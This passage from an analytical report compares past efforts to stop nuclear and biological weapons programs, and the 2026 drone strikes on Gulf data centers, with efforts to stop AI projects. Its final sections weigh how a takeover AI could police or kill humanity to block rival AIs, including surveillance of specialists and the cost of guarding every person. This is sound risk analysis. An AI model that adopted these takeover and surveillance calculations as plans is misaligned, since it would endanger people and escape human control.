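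Surveys after Saddam's fall found no such increase. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in 2017 that his government had manipulated the earlier data to get the sanctions lifted. The later surveys agree closely, so the figure of half a million is probably far too high, though no equally well-supported figure has replaced it.

Sanctions still caused shortages of food, medicine and spare parts, though their effects are hard to separate from those of the bombing. According to GAO, air attacks in 1991 cut Iraq's electricity generation from about 9,500 megawatts to about 1,000. Water and sewage plants depended on that power, and sanctions then slowed repairs.

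### The 2015 agreement with Iran

The inspectors in Iraq were enforcing terms on a defeated country, but Iran had not been defeated when it agreed to limit its nuclear program. It made the agreement with the United States and five other powers in July 2015, in return for relief from sanctions. Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship nearly all of its enriched uranium abroad, stop enriching at Fordo, and fill the core of its unfinished reactor near Arak with concrete. IAEA inspectors monitored its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops.

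The quantities in the table are rounded, and the estimates of time in the last row are American ones.

| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | about 6,100 | more than 20,000 |
| Enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | at most 300 kg | about 9,900 kg |
| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% | 60% |
| Time to make material for one bomb | two to three months | about a year | about a week |

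The stockpile limit was particularly effective. The permitted 300 kilograms, measured as uranium hexafluoride, contained only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. That is less than a third of what the IAEA estimates a bomb requires, so Iran would not have had enough for one weapon even if it had hidden the entire stockpile.

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and returned below it each time. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the enrichment limits until July 2019, then exceeded them until the war of 2025.

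Critics had objected that the agreement did not cover missiles, gave Iran money it could spend on armed groups abroad, and would expire. The limit on centrifuge numbers was due to loosen after ten years, in early 2026, but the limits on the stockpile and on enrichment would have lasted until 2031. If all sides had kept to the agreement, Iran would not now have a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent that nobody can account for.

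The agreement also depended on pressure. New America's *When Force Replaces Frameworks* (2026) argues that sanctions and the possibility of escalation helped bring Iran into negotiations and kept it in compliance. That is plausible, but the pressure worked because Iran could escape it by accepting limits. When the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018 even though Iran was complying, Iran had much less reason to continue.

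### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to more sites, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty, and the crisis of 1994 followed.

The Agreed Framework, which ended the crisis, froze North Korea's small reactor, its reprocessing plant and the construction of two larger reactors. In return, the United States arranged for fuel oil and promised two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. Inspectors lived near the frozen site and watched it for eight years, but they had no right to search the rest of the country.

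In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and cut off its fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that the inspectors had been monitoring. It tested a bomb in October 2006 and now has several dozen. Talks among six countries failed to reverse the program.

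Each side blames the other for the collapse, and both had broken promises. The American deliveries were late, and North Korea was pursuing enrichment with technology from Pakistan while claiming to have frozen its program.

The two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never finished them. By the measures of success used for attacks, the Agreed Framework produced a long net delay and a permanently smaller arsenal, but it did not keep North Korea from getting the bomb.

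### South Africa and Libya

By Kelley's count, South Africa built seven nuclear devices in the 1980s. It had secretly dismantled them by 1991, before any inspector arrived. In 1993 it announced this and invited the IAEA to verify it. The agency could account for the uranium, though this was complicated. Confirming what had happened to the weapons was harder, because South Africa had destroyed most of the records along with them.

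South Africa's government had come to see the bomb as a burden. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the country's white rulers were preparing to give up power. Inspections let other governments believe that South Africa had disarmed, though they did not cause it to disarm. Those governments trusted South Africa enough to let it keep a large amount of highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards.

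Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003. It had bought centrifuge equipment and instructions for building a bomb from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had never built a working enrichment plant from what it bought. The United States removed the key equipment and material from the country, including a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride.

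Kelley attributes Libya's decision to the invasion of Iraq that March. If he is right, the invasion helped to end a real nuclear program, although the Iraqi program used to justify it did not exist. But Libya had been negotiating for years to escape sanctions imposed after its agents bombed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In October 2003 the United States and its allies had also intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which proved that they knew about the program. All three pressures gave Libya reason to abandon the program, and because it was failing, Libya lost little by giving it up.

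The former Soviet republics of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the nuclear warheads they had inherited in 1991. In 1994, with the Kazakh government's agreement, the United States quietly removed from Kazakhstan about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for some 20 bombs.

### What did the work

Inspections, sanctions, controls on supplies and the government's own choice usually operated together. In an interview quoted alongside Baute's article, ElBaradei credited a "combination of sanctions and inspections" with disarming Iraq. The cases differ enough that we can separate the effects of each factor a little.

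Inspectors deserve most of the credit for physically dismantling Iraq's program, because the bombing had left so much of it in place and Iraq was trying to hide it. They probably also discouraged new work, since Iraq had to assume they might turn up anywhere. But Saddam stopped active work in 1991, soon after his defeat and before most of the dismantling. He had good reason to stop, since an active program would have kept the sanctions in place.

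The years from 1998 to 2002 are the best test of sanctions without inspections. Iraq did not revive its nuclear program in those years, though it had made rapid progress in the four years before the Gulf War, when it had money and foreign suppliers. Duelfer told the Senate that Iraq's ability to produce weapons had weakened under the sanctions, The Washington Times (2004) reported. The test is imperfect because inspectors had already removed the uranium and destroyed the plants by 1998. Sanctions only had to prevent a restart almost from nothing, which is easier than stopping a working program.

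A small part of the sanctions on Iraq may have produced most of their benefit in limiting its nuclear program. Between May 2002 and March 2003, the IAEA reviewed 9,965 submissions about proposed sales to Iraq. Nine contained prohibited items and another 69 contained items that needed closer review, together less than 1 percent of the total. The true demand for such goods was higher, because sellers knew about the screening and smugglers avoided it. Even so, the figures suggest that controls on a short list of equipment could have achieved much of that benefit without restricting ordinary trade. Cutting Iraq's income harmed civilians more than equipment controls did, though it also left Saddam less money for smuggling.

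Supply controls by themselves have a mixed record. Iraq got around them in the 1980s with help from German companies, and Libya did so through Khan. The controls work best against a government that cannot make the equipment itself, and Iran learned to make its own.

The government's own choice decided the outcome in both South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons, and North Korea, which built them despite every effort to stop it. A government that will accept isolation to get a bomb, and can threaten a neighbor's capital with artillery, has little reason to let inspectors into every building.

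### Consent or defeat

Inspectors need a government's permission to enter a country. South Africa and Libya gave it by choice, Iran gave it in exchange for sanctions relief, and Iraq gave it because it had lost a war. Dillon and Baute describe the access inspectors had in Iraq as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede". Ordinary agreements give the IAEA the right to demand special inspections, but Kelley writes that it has effectively forfeited this right by almost never using it, for fear of a confrontation.

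Both arrangements can break down. North Korea withdrew its consent in 2003. In Iran's case, the United States left first, so the side demanding limits also has to keep its word. After the bombing of 2025, Iran restricted inspections by law. Grossi objected that the law could not bind the agency, according to a September 2025 report by Iran International. He was legally right, but that did not get inspectors back in. Governments may also remember that rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011, less than eight years after he gave up his program. North Korea publicly cited Libya as proof that disarming had been a trap.

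Defeat gave inspectors stronger powers than consent did, but the 1991 war probably killed tens of thousands of Iraqis, most of them soldiers. The defeat also left Saddam in charge, so he could obstruct the inspectors for years, and by 1998 the Security Council was too divided to make him stop. An AI strong enough to kill everyone could presumably impose a defeat at least as severe as Iraq's without killing everyone, but it would then have to keep the losers from obstructing inspections.

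## How AI projects differ from nuclear programs as targets

Bombers and inspectors trying to stop a nuclear program can both focus on plutonium and enriched uranium. Advanced AI also depends on a scarce input, chips, but developers can copy a model once they have trained it.

The table compares AI with nuclear weapons and also with biological weapons, which are in some ways a closer match.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
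|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Advanced chips |
| Visible sites | Reactors are distinctive, enrichment plants less so | Can be small and look like ordinary drug factories | Data centers are conspicuous, but their use is not |
| Time to rebuild | Usually years | Short for a small site | Over six months for data centers hit in 2026, years for a chip plant |
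| Skilled people | Thousands, with few weapon designers | A small team or tens of thousands | Thousands, spread over many companies and countries |
| Civilian use | Power and medicine | Medicine and farming | Most of the economy |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Living organisms reproduce | As easy as copying any large file |

### Chips and the few plants that make them

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, compare AI chips with uranium. They argue that states that secured uranium in the nuclear era could enforce rules and limit the spread of weapons, and that chips now have similar strategic importance.

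Chip production does have chokepoints. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it prints their finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. New plants take years to build. TSMC broke ground on its first large plant in Arizona in 2021 and began mass production there at the end of 2024. A customer cut off from these plants would have trouble finding another supplier, much as Syria did after losing its reactor.

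Destroying chip plants would stop the supply of new chips, but the chips already installed would keep working. Iran was in a similar position after June 2025, when it had lost its centrifuges but still had its enriched uranium. In the formula for net delay, *D* (the work the attack destroyed) would be large for a project that needs many more chips than exist today, but could be close to zero for one that can train its model on chips already in use.

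An attacker would therefore also have to deal with the installed chips, which are in many places. Amazon alone groups its data centers into 39 regions around the world, each with at least three separate zones, for a total of at least 117 zones. The list of targets would be much shorter if a rival needed a very large training run, because few sites have enough chips and electricity.

Governments also have the gentler option of controlling where chips go. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to track chip shipments and inventories, stop smuggling, and require features that let a chip report its location. This resembles the UN's screening of sales to Iraq, except that centrifuges had no way to report their location. Tracking works best on chips that have not been sold yet, because a buyer who already has thousands of untracked chips can keep using them.

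### Visible buildings with an unknown purpose

Data centers are massive buildings that are hard to hide, the computing professor Mike Chapple told the Associated Press (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). They also need cooling equipment and heavy power lines. The largest ones would be easier for an attacker to find than al-Kibar was for the Israelis.

It is harder to find out what a data center is used for. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, points out that cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or where they run each customer's work. They can also move work between regions with little interruption. The al-Kibar reactor had no plausible use outside a weapons program, while a data center might train an AI model one week and process card payments the next.

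As with al-Shifa, the Sudanese factory that American missiles destroyed on weak evidence, an attacker may not know what a building is used for. An attacker who cannot tell which data center is training a rival AI has to hit many ordinary ones or risk missing the right one. Bystanders would also suffer far more than in an attack on a centrifuge plant, because banks, hospitals and governments now depend on the same data centers.

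Key people are also harder to single out in AI projects. Iran's weapons research relied on a few older experts in explosives and neutron initiators. AI researchers work for many competing companies and universities, change jobs often, and have published much of what they know. Training the largest models still takes tacit knowledge, so a campaign against the most experienced teams might slow the field for a while. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that AI systems may contribute more and more to AI development. Some of the skill would then be in the models and would spread when they were copied.

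### How AI capability spreads by copying

Nuclear knowledge also spreads by copying, but the bomb instructions Libya bought from A. Q. Khan's network saved it only some research and none of the work of enriching uranium.

People can copy a finished AI model. A company may publish the model's weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese developers do, or a thief or an employee may take them. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online, and Meta could not get them back.

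Developers can also imitate a model without having its weights. In distillation, they send many questions to a stronger model, collect its answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained six smaller models, released by other companies, on about 800,000 examples generated largely with its model R1. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. Methods can spread too, since a competitor who reads how a technique works can try it on different hardware.

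The American government now treats distillation as a security problem. According to The Next Web, three of its security agencies issued an advisory on September 8, 2026, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

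Two months after the advisory, it was still disputed how much distillation had helped Chinese developers. In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing an unnamed American official, that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The official had an interest in blaming copying for Chinese progress, and the developers' side had an interest in playing it down. Both claims are consistent with the point that outsiders can acquire part of a model's ability by using it through an ordinary account.

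Copying has limits. A developer who distills a model needs chips and a fairly good model to start from, and the result usually falls short of the original in some respects. Nobody can distill or steal a superintelligence before someone builds it. Copying therefore helps most when a project is slightly behind the leader, and least when people are starting again after losing both their models and their computers.

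The number of copies of a model's weights matters most to an attacker. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and erasing any one copy, its chance of erasing them all is 60 percent with ten copies and less than 1 percent with a hundred. The same calculation applies to killing everyone who has a skill, but training a new expert takes years, while copying a file takes minutes or hours.

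### Biological weapons and the Soviet program

Biological weapons have been the hardest weapons to control because they require no scarce material like plutonium. The organisms occur in nature, and a small culture can grow into a large one. The equipment is much the same as that used to make vaccines or animal feed, and Iraq claimed that its Al Hakam weapons plant was an animal feed factory.

The Soviet biological weapons program shows how much a government can hide under these conditions. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but has no inspectors. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but did secret weapons research. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had more than 30,000 staff, about half of the whole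 program's workforce.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth, but some Western scientists accepted the official story, and proof came only in the 1990s. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, reached Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed.

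The Soviet program was enormous, yet it stayed largely hidden for almost twenty years. Smaller sites would have been even harder to find, but the plants escaped discovery mainly because they looked civilian and outsiders could not enter. An AI project could stay hidden for the same reasons, even in a data center visible from the road.

The treaty failed in this case, and Western governments never seriously considered bombing a superpower's laboratories. But nobody tried combining intrusive inspections with suppliers' records, which had worked in Iraq. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, so other states could not force it to accept inspectors. The case is strong evidence against relying on promises, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful attacker with access to the sites could have done.

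Biological weapons have spread less widely than one might expect, given that they require no scarce material. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. A lack of practical skill seems to have been the barrier. AI falls between nuclear and biological weapons. Training a leading model still requires equipment that is as hard to replace as a reactor, but the trained weights are easier to copy than bacteria are to grow.

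### The attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026

The first evidence of what happens when a state bombs large commercial data centers came in 2026. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI describes these as the first physical attacks on public cloud infrastructure.

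Sources disagree on when Bahrain was first affected. RUSI dates the damage to March 1, and w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) dates it to March 2. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article, dates the first attack there to April 30. That date must be wrong, because Chan reported on March 3 that Amazon had announced the damage late the day before. The error probably comes from Amazon's public status page, where the latest update in July was still one from April 30 about the Emirates.

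Iran then widened its threats. On March 11 a news outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from a Washington research institute, breaks the list down by company:

| Company | Sites on Iran's list |
|---|---|
| IBM | 6 |
| Amazon | 5 |
| Microsoft | 5 |
| Google | 4 |
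| Nvidia | 3 |
| Oracle | 3 |
| Palantir | 3 |

On April 1, Iran hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that an attack also damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes. On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired missiles at Amazon's site in Bahrain and claimed to have destroyed its central infrastructure. They called this retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant Iran was building at Darkhovin.

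A strike on March 11 also hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held the payroll data of the Revolutionary Guards and the army, and some of their members went unpaid for a time. CSIS does not name the attacker, but CNN writes that the United States attacked one of Iran's data centers in response to Iran's strikes. By early August, CNN had counted at least five data centers attacked by one side or the other.

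Amazon said in September that it could not restart its sites in Bahrain or one of its three zones in the Emirates, and that it was still working on the other two, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Six months after a few cheap drones hit them, the sites were still largely offline. Most customers had moved their work to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

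### What the attacks show about buildings

The attacks showed that data centers are fragile. Their fences, cameras and guards protect against intruders but not drones. At the Amazon sites, the drones damaged the structure and cut off power, and water from firefighting did further damage. An insurance executive told CNN that little can be done to harden such buildings, which are essentially warehouses full of expensive equipment.

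Amazon had prepared for the loss of a building, but its preparations assumed accidents. The zones in a region are separate, so a fire or a power failure in one should not affect the others. If each of three zones had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail in the same year once in a million years. But they are also within 100 kilometers of each other, and an enemy that can reach one of them can reach the others the same night. Amazon admitted that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*. ("AZ" stands for availability zone.)

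Attacks can also scare off investors, as the Osirak raid scared off Iraq's French supplier. A broker told CNN that some clients were reconsidering new data centers and that some insurers would no longer cover certain risks.

The main response so far has been to disperse. The Emirates had planned a single five-gigawatt AI campus covering about ten square miles near Abu Dhabi. The government is now changing this plan, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the replacement as a network of smaller, hardened sites. A Chinese account of the same reporting, *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that the first phase will probably go ahead with better protection, and that officials are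 considering underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains.

Iraq and Iran responded to attacks on their nuclear programs in the same way. But burying AI hardware has a drawback that burying centrifuges does not. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a one-gigawatt data center inside a mountain must shed about a gigawatt of heat. The cooling equipment and power lines would remain visible and open to attack.

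### What the attacks leave open about AI development

RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, send a message to anyone supporting the American military, and disrupt daily life. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building a more capable AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the data centers became targets because the American military used the same cloud as Gulf banks. By its account, the military used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's infrastructure, to help identify targets in Iran. But a researcher at Georgia Tech pointed out that it is unclear whether the buildings Iran hit did any of this work, and RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know.

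The known damage was to banking, payments and other everyday services. None of the accounts describes an interrupted training run, so the attacks provide no evidence of how long such an interruption would delay a new model.

Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. Customers without a copy elsewhere lost their data permanently. A developer that keeps copies of its model weights in several countries would be like the customers who had backups elsewhere, who lost a building's worth of computing capacity for a while but kept their data.

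The fact that customers moved easily is weaker evidence that AI development could survive a determined attack. They could move because Iran had hit only two of Amazon's 39 regions. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon was also planning to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A few weeks before its September announcement, Amazon had unveiled a $6 billion campus in Louisiana. An attacker able to strike everywhere at once would leave customers with copies of their data but few machines to use them on. The attacks fit the comparison with nuclear programs in that the hardware was vulnerable and the information was hard to destroy.

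### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want states to use this vulnerability to keep each other in check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) starts with a state that tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else. The state could lose control of the AI and endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate its rivals. Either prospect gives rivals reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this and avoids an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation among AI powers, though keeping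 it stable would take work.

The rivals would have a range of measures, which the paper arranges from mild to severe:

1. Espionage, to learn what the other side is building.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, much as Stuxnet spoiled centrifuges.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data center or the power and cooling it depends on.
4. Physical attacks on data centers.
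5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other in advance what would make them escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building AI data centers far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside.

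### Objections to MAIM and the replies

A threat of sabotage works only if rivals can tell when to carry it out. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals might miss a breakthrough or wrongly believe one had happened. The number of chips is a poor guide to a project's progress if researchers find ways to do more with fewer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, says that visibility is probably high now because the leading training runs need many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

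Barnett and Scher also point out that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other small groups from stealing the weights, but weak enough for rival states to spy on the work and sabotage it. A company cannot easily set its defenses at that level. If the weights leak, they can be copied, and sabotaging the original project no longer removes the danger.

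Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are poorly protected against foreign intelligence services and that states could agree to inspections. Inspections would help most, because the inspectors in Iraq learned things that no satellite could have shown. But a government that accepts inspections has already gone a long way toward an agreement on limits, and the threat of sabotage then becomes a way to enforce that agreement.

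States can also harden or disperse their data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that burying a large one would take several times as long as building it above ground and cost far more, and that the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. The heat that data centers produce makes their time and cost estimates more plausible. But the Emirates are considering underground sites after losing a few buildings, and a great power that expected a decisive advantage from AI might pay much more.

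Escalation is the most serious difficulty. Soon after the paper appeared in March 2025, three RAND strategists, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens a state that launches an attack, but MAIM threatens a state for what it builds, so carrying out the threat means striking first, as Israel did at Osirak. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build advanced AI, though they think carefully designed deterrence might help discourage racing.

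In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence can work with imperfect information, and that its risks must be compared with those of the alternatives. The comparison is fair, since an unrestrained race could also end in war or loss of control, but it does not show that states would limit themselves to milder forms of attack. In Iran, Israel and the United States moved from malware to assassination to bombing over about fifteen years, and the bombing led to a regional war.

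Physical attacks on data centers took place in 2026, but they happened during a war that had already begun, so they did not set off the wider war that critics of MAIM fear. The attacks have also led to demands for a stronger response. CSIS wants the United States to announce that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country, and to meet the first test of this policy with "decisive force". Such a policy might protect commercial data centers from a state like Iran, but it would make the fourth rung of the ladder much more dangerous between two nuclear powers.

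No government has publicly adopted MAIM, and nobody has tested it between the United States and China, the two countries for which it matters most. Iran's campaign is only a distant analogy, but it includes a public threat against AI projects, followed by attacks. Iran named the Emirates' main AI campus as a target. The Emirati government did not cancel the project, and G42, the state-backed company building the campus, says work is on schedule.

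## Whether an AI could do better than states without mass killing

Iran's drones and threats did not stop the Emirates from building an AI campus, and much stronger states have struggled to stop nuclear programs. According to premise 3, an AI would struggle too, so preventing a rival without killing everyone would be less reliable or take more resources. These failures support the premise only where their causes would also hold back a superintelligence.

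Much depends on how strong the AI is. Here, a weak AI is one that people could still defeat, even if it is better than them at most intellectual work. It may also need people to supply its electricity and chips. A dominant AI runs its own industry, and no army or government can seriously threaten it.

### Four limits on states

Poor intelligence spoiled many efforts to stop weapons programs, including the bombing of Iraq in 1991 and of Iran since 2025. A superintelligence could compare far more messages, satellite images and purchase records than any agency's staff, and it could break into more computers. The UK's AI Security Institute reported earlier in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Israel got its proof of the Syrian reactor from one official's computer, so better hacking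 could make a large difference.

An AI could not reach everything by hacking. People who knew a hostile AI was reading their computers would use machines with no network connection, write on paper and talk in person. A dominant AI could watch the places where they met, but a weak AI could not do that without giving itself away, so it would see only what people left connected. However, a secret project to build a rival AI would eventually need chips to run it.

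Governments have also feared retaliation. President Bush declined to bomb al-Kibar partly for this reason, and a weak AI would have at least as much to fear. Its data centers would be as fragile as Amazon's were in the Gulf, and people could cut off its power. Mass killing would provoke a much stronger response than sabotage, so fear of retaliation should deter a weak AI from mass killing more strongly than from milder measures. A dominant AI would have little reason to fear retaliation for either.

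The third limit is that attackers usually leave. Iraq built up its secret program after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor and left, and North Korea returned to making plutonium after it expelled inspectors. Occupying a country, as the Allies did in Germany and Japan after 1945, avoids this problem but is expensive. A dominant AI could stay everywhere for as long as it liked, because it would not have to bring soldiers home or persuade voters. This is its biggest advantage over states, since much of what went wrong for them happened after they left.

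Law and public opinion have kept states from killing whole populations, but also from taking many less extreme measures against weapons programs. Indian officials, for example, feared condemnation if they bombed a single Pakistani enrichment plant. An AI with no conscience or regard for law could kill more easily, but it could also police more effectively by confiscating every advanced chip or detaining every leading researcher, which no government could do worldwide.

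A weak AI might still care what people thought of it, because it could need human allies. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people could help an AI keep those allies during a transitional period.

### A formula for policing and killing

Suppose people make *n* attempts to build a rival, and the AI stops each one with probability *p*. It stops all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. For an AI that gives no weight to human lives, killing is then favored only if

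(1 − *p*ⁿ) × *L* + *m* > *k*.

Here *L* is the AI's loss if a rival appears, and *m* is its loss from monitoring people and stopping their projects. Its loss from killing people, *k*, includes the effort and the expected loss if the attack fails or leaves survivors who can build a rival. This is the comparison from the start of the report with the value of human survival set to zero.

The table gives the chance that at least one attempt gets through.

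| Chance of stopping each attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 99.9999% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Stopping 99 percent of attempts would be an excellent record for an intelligence agency, but an AI with that record would more likely than not face a rival after 100 attempts. If it stopped 99.99 percent, the risk would fall to about 1 percent. This calculation is the best mathematical support for premise 3, because policing has to stop every attempt to prevent a rival.

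The table assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones would not be. Many projects might exploit the same gap in the AI's surveillance and so succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, if the AI had a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through would be 1 percent, not 63 percent. Learning could raise or lower the risk, because people would study how the AI caught earlier projects and the AI would study how they had tried to hide.

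The number of attempts could also vary. An AI that controlled the supply of advanced chips would face fewer serious attempts than one that waited for projects to start and then tried to find and stop them. After seeing attempts fail, people might give up, as Syria apparently did after losing its reactor, or they might try harder, as Iraq did.

The time each attempt takes matters even more. Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of finding a project in any given month. A project that takes a year has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of going undetected, so the chance that at least one of 100 such projects succeeds is about 2.4 percent. A project that takes two months has a 1 in 4 chance of going undetected, and the AI would have almost no chance of stopping all 100 of those. Policing is therefore much easier while building a rival requires a long training run than when people already have copies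 of a powerful model and need only improve it.

Soares's footnote compares the work of monitoring people with that of killing them, but leaves out the chance that killing fails. If an attack on humanity had a 5 percent chance of making the AI lose everything, *k* would be at least 5 percent of *L*. Policing with a 1 percent chance of failure would then be better unless monitoring took up more than 4 percent of *L*. An incomplete attack is also dangerous. Killing 99.9 percent of people would leave about eight million, who would all have good reason to want a weapon against the AI. They would probably have lost most of the industry they needed to build one, so the danger would depend on what equipment survived.

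### The replies to Soares

In a comment under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano writes that he thinks an AI takeover is about as likely as not to kill billions of people. But he argues that Soares gives poor reasons for expecting this and should put numbers on them. He guesses that killing humans would increase the resources available to an AI by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

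Christiano thinks that preventing human interference would also take a very powerful AI almost no resources. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend far less than a trillionth of its resources on security against humanity and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by people. The formula's terms for the risk and cost of policing would then both be close to zero. Christiano doesn't derive these figures, and no historical case could confirm a risk that small, so they are best read as a judgment about how far ahead of humanity such an AI would be.

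Christiano reaches a different conclusion about weaker AIs. Killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weaker AI to win a conflict, and the AI might have no other reliable way to make people harmless. The danger is greatest when several AIs are fighting each other. A whole society of AIs loses almost nothing by expanding a few days later, but an AI that expands a few days before its competitors may take a much larger share of resources. Christiano considers such a war the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The war would result from rivalry between AIs that already exist, so killing people would not prevent it.

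Another commenter replied to the footnote about monitoring that several superintelligent police for each person would need few resources compared with the energy that keeps the person's body going. The police, the commenter added, would only be more copies of the AIs and robots used everywhere else in the AI's society.

The arithmetic supports this if the AI has very efficient computers. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Five guards that each ran on the same power would use 100 watts, about as much as a resting human body. Guarding all eight billion people this way would take about 0.8 terawatts, roughly a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. An AI that had enclosed the sun would need only about one part in 500 trillion of its energy supply for this. The guards' robot bodies and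 sensors would need more, but even a thousand times as much would be a tiny share of that supply.

An advanced AI chip today draws about a kilowatt. If each guard needed one chip, five guards per person would require about 40 terawatts, roughly twice the power that people now get from all sources. A weak AI could not guard everyone, but it might not need to, because few people know how to train a leading model. Guarding 100,000 specialists the same way would take half a gigawatt, a tenth of the power planned for the Emirates' AI campus. The AI would still have to identify the specialists and keep others from learning their skills.

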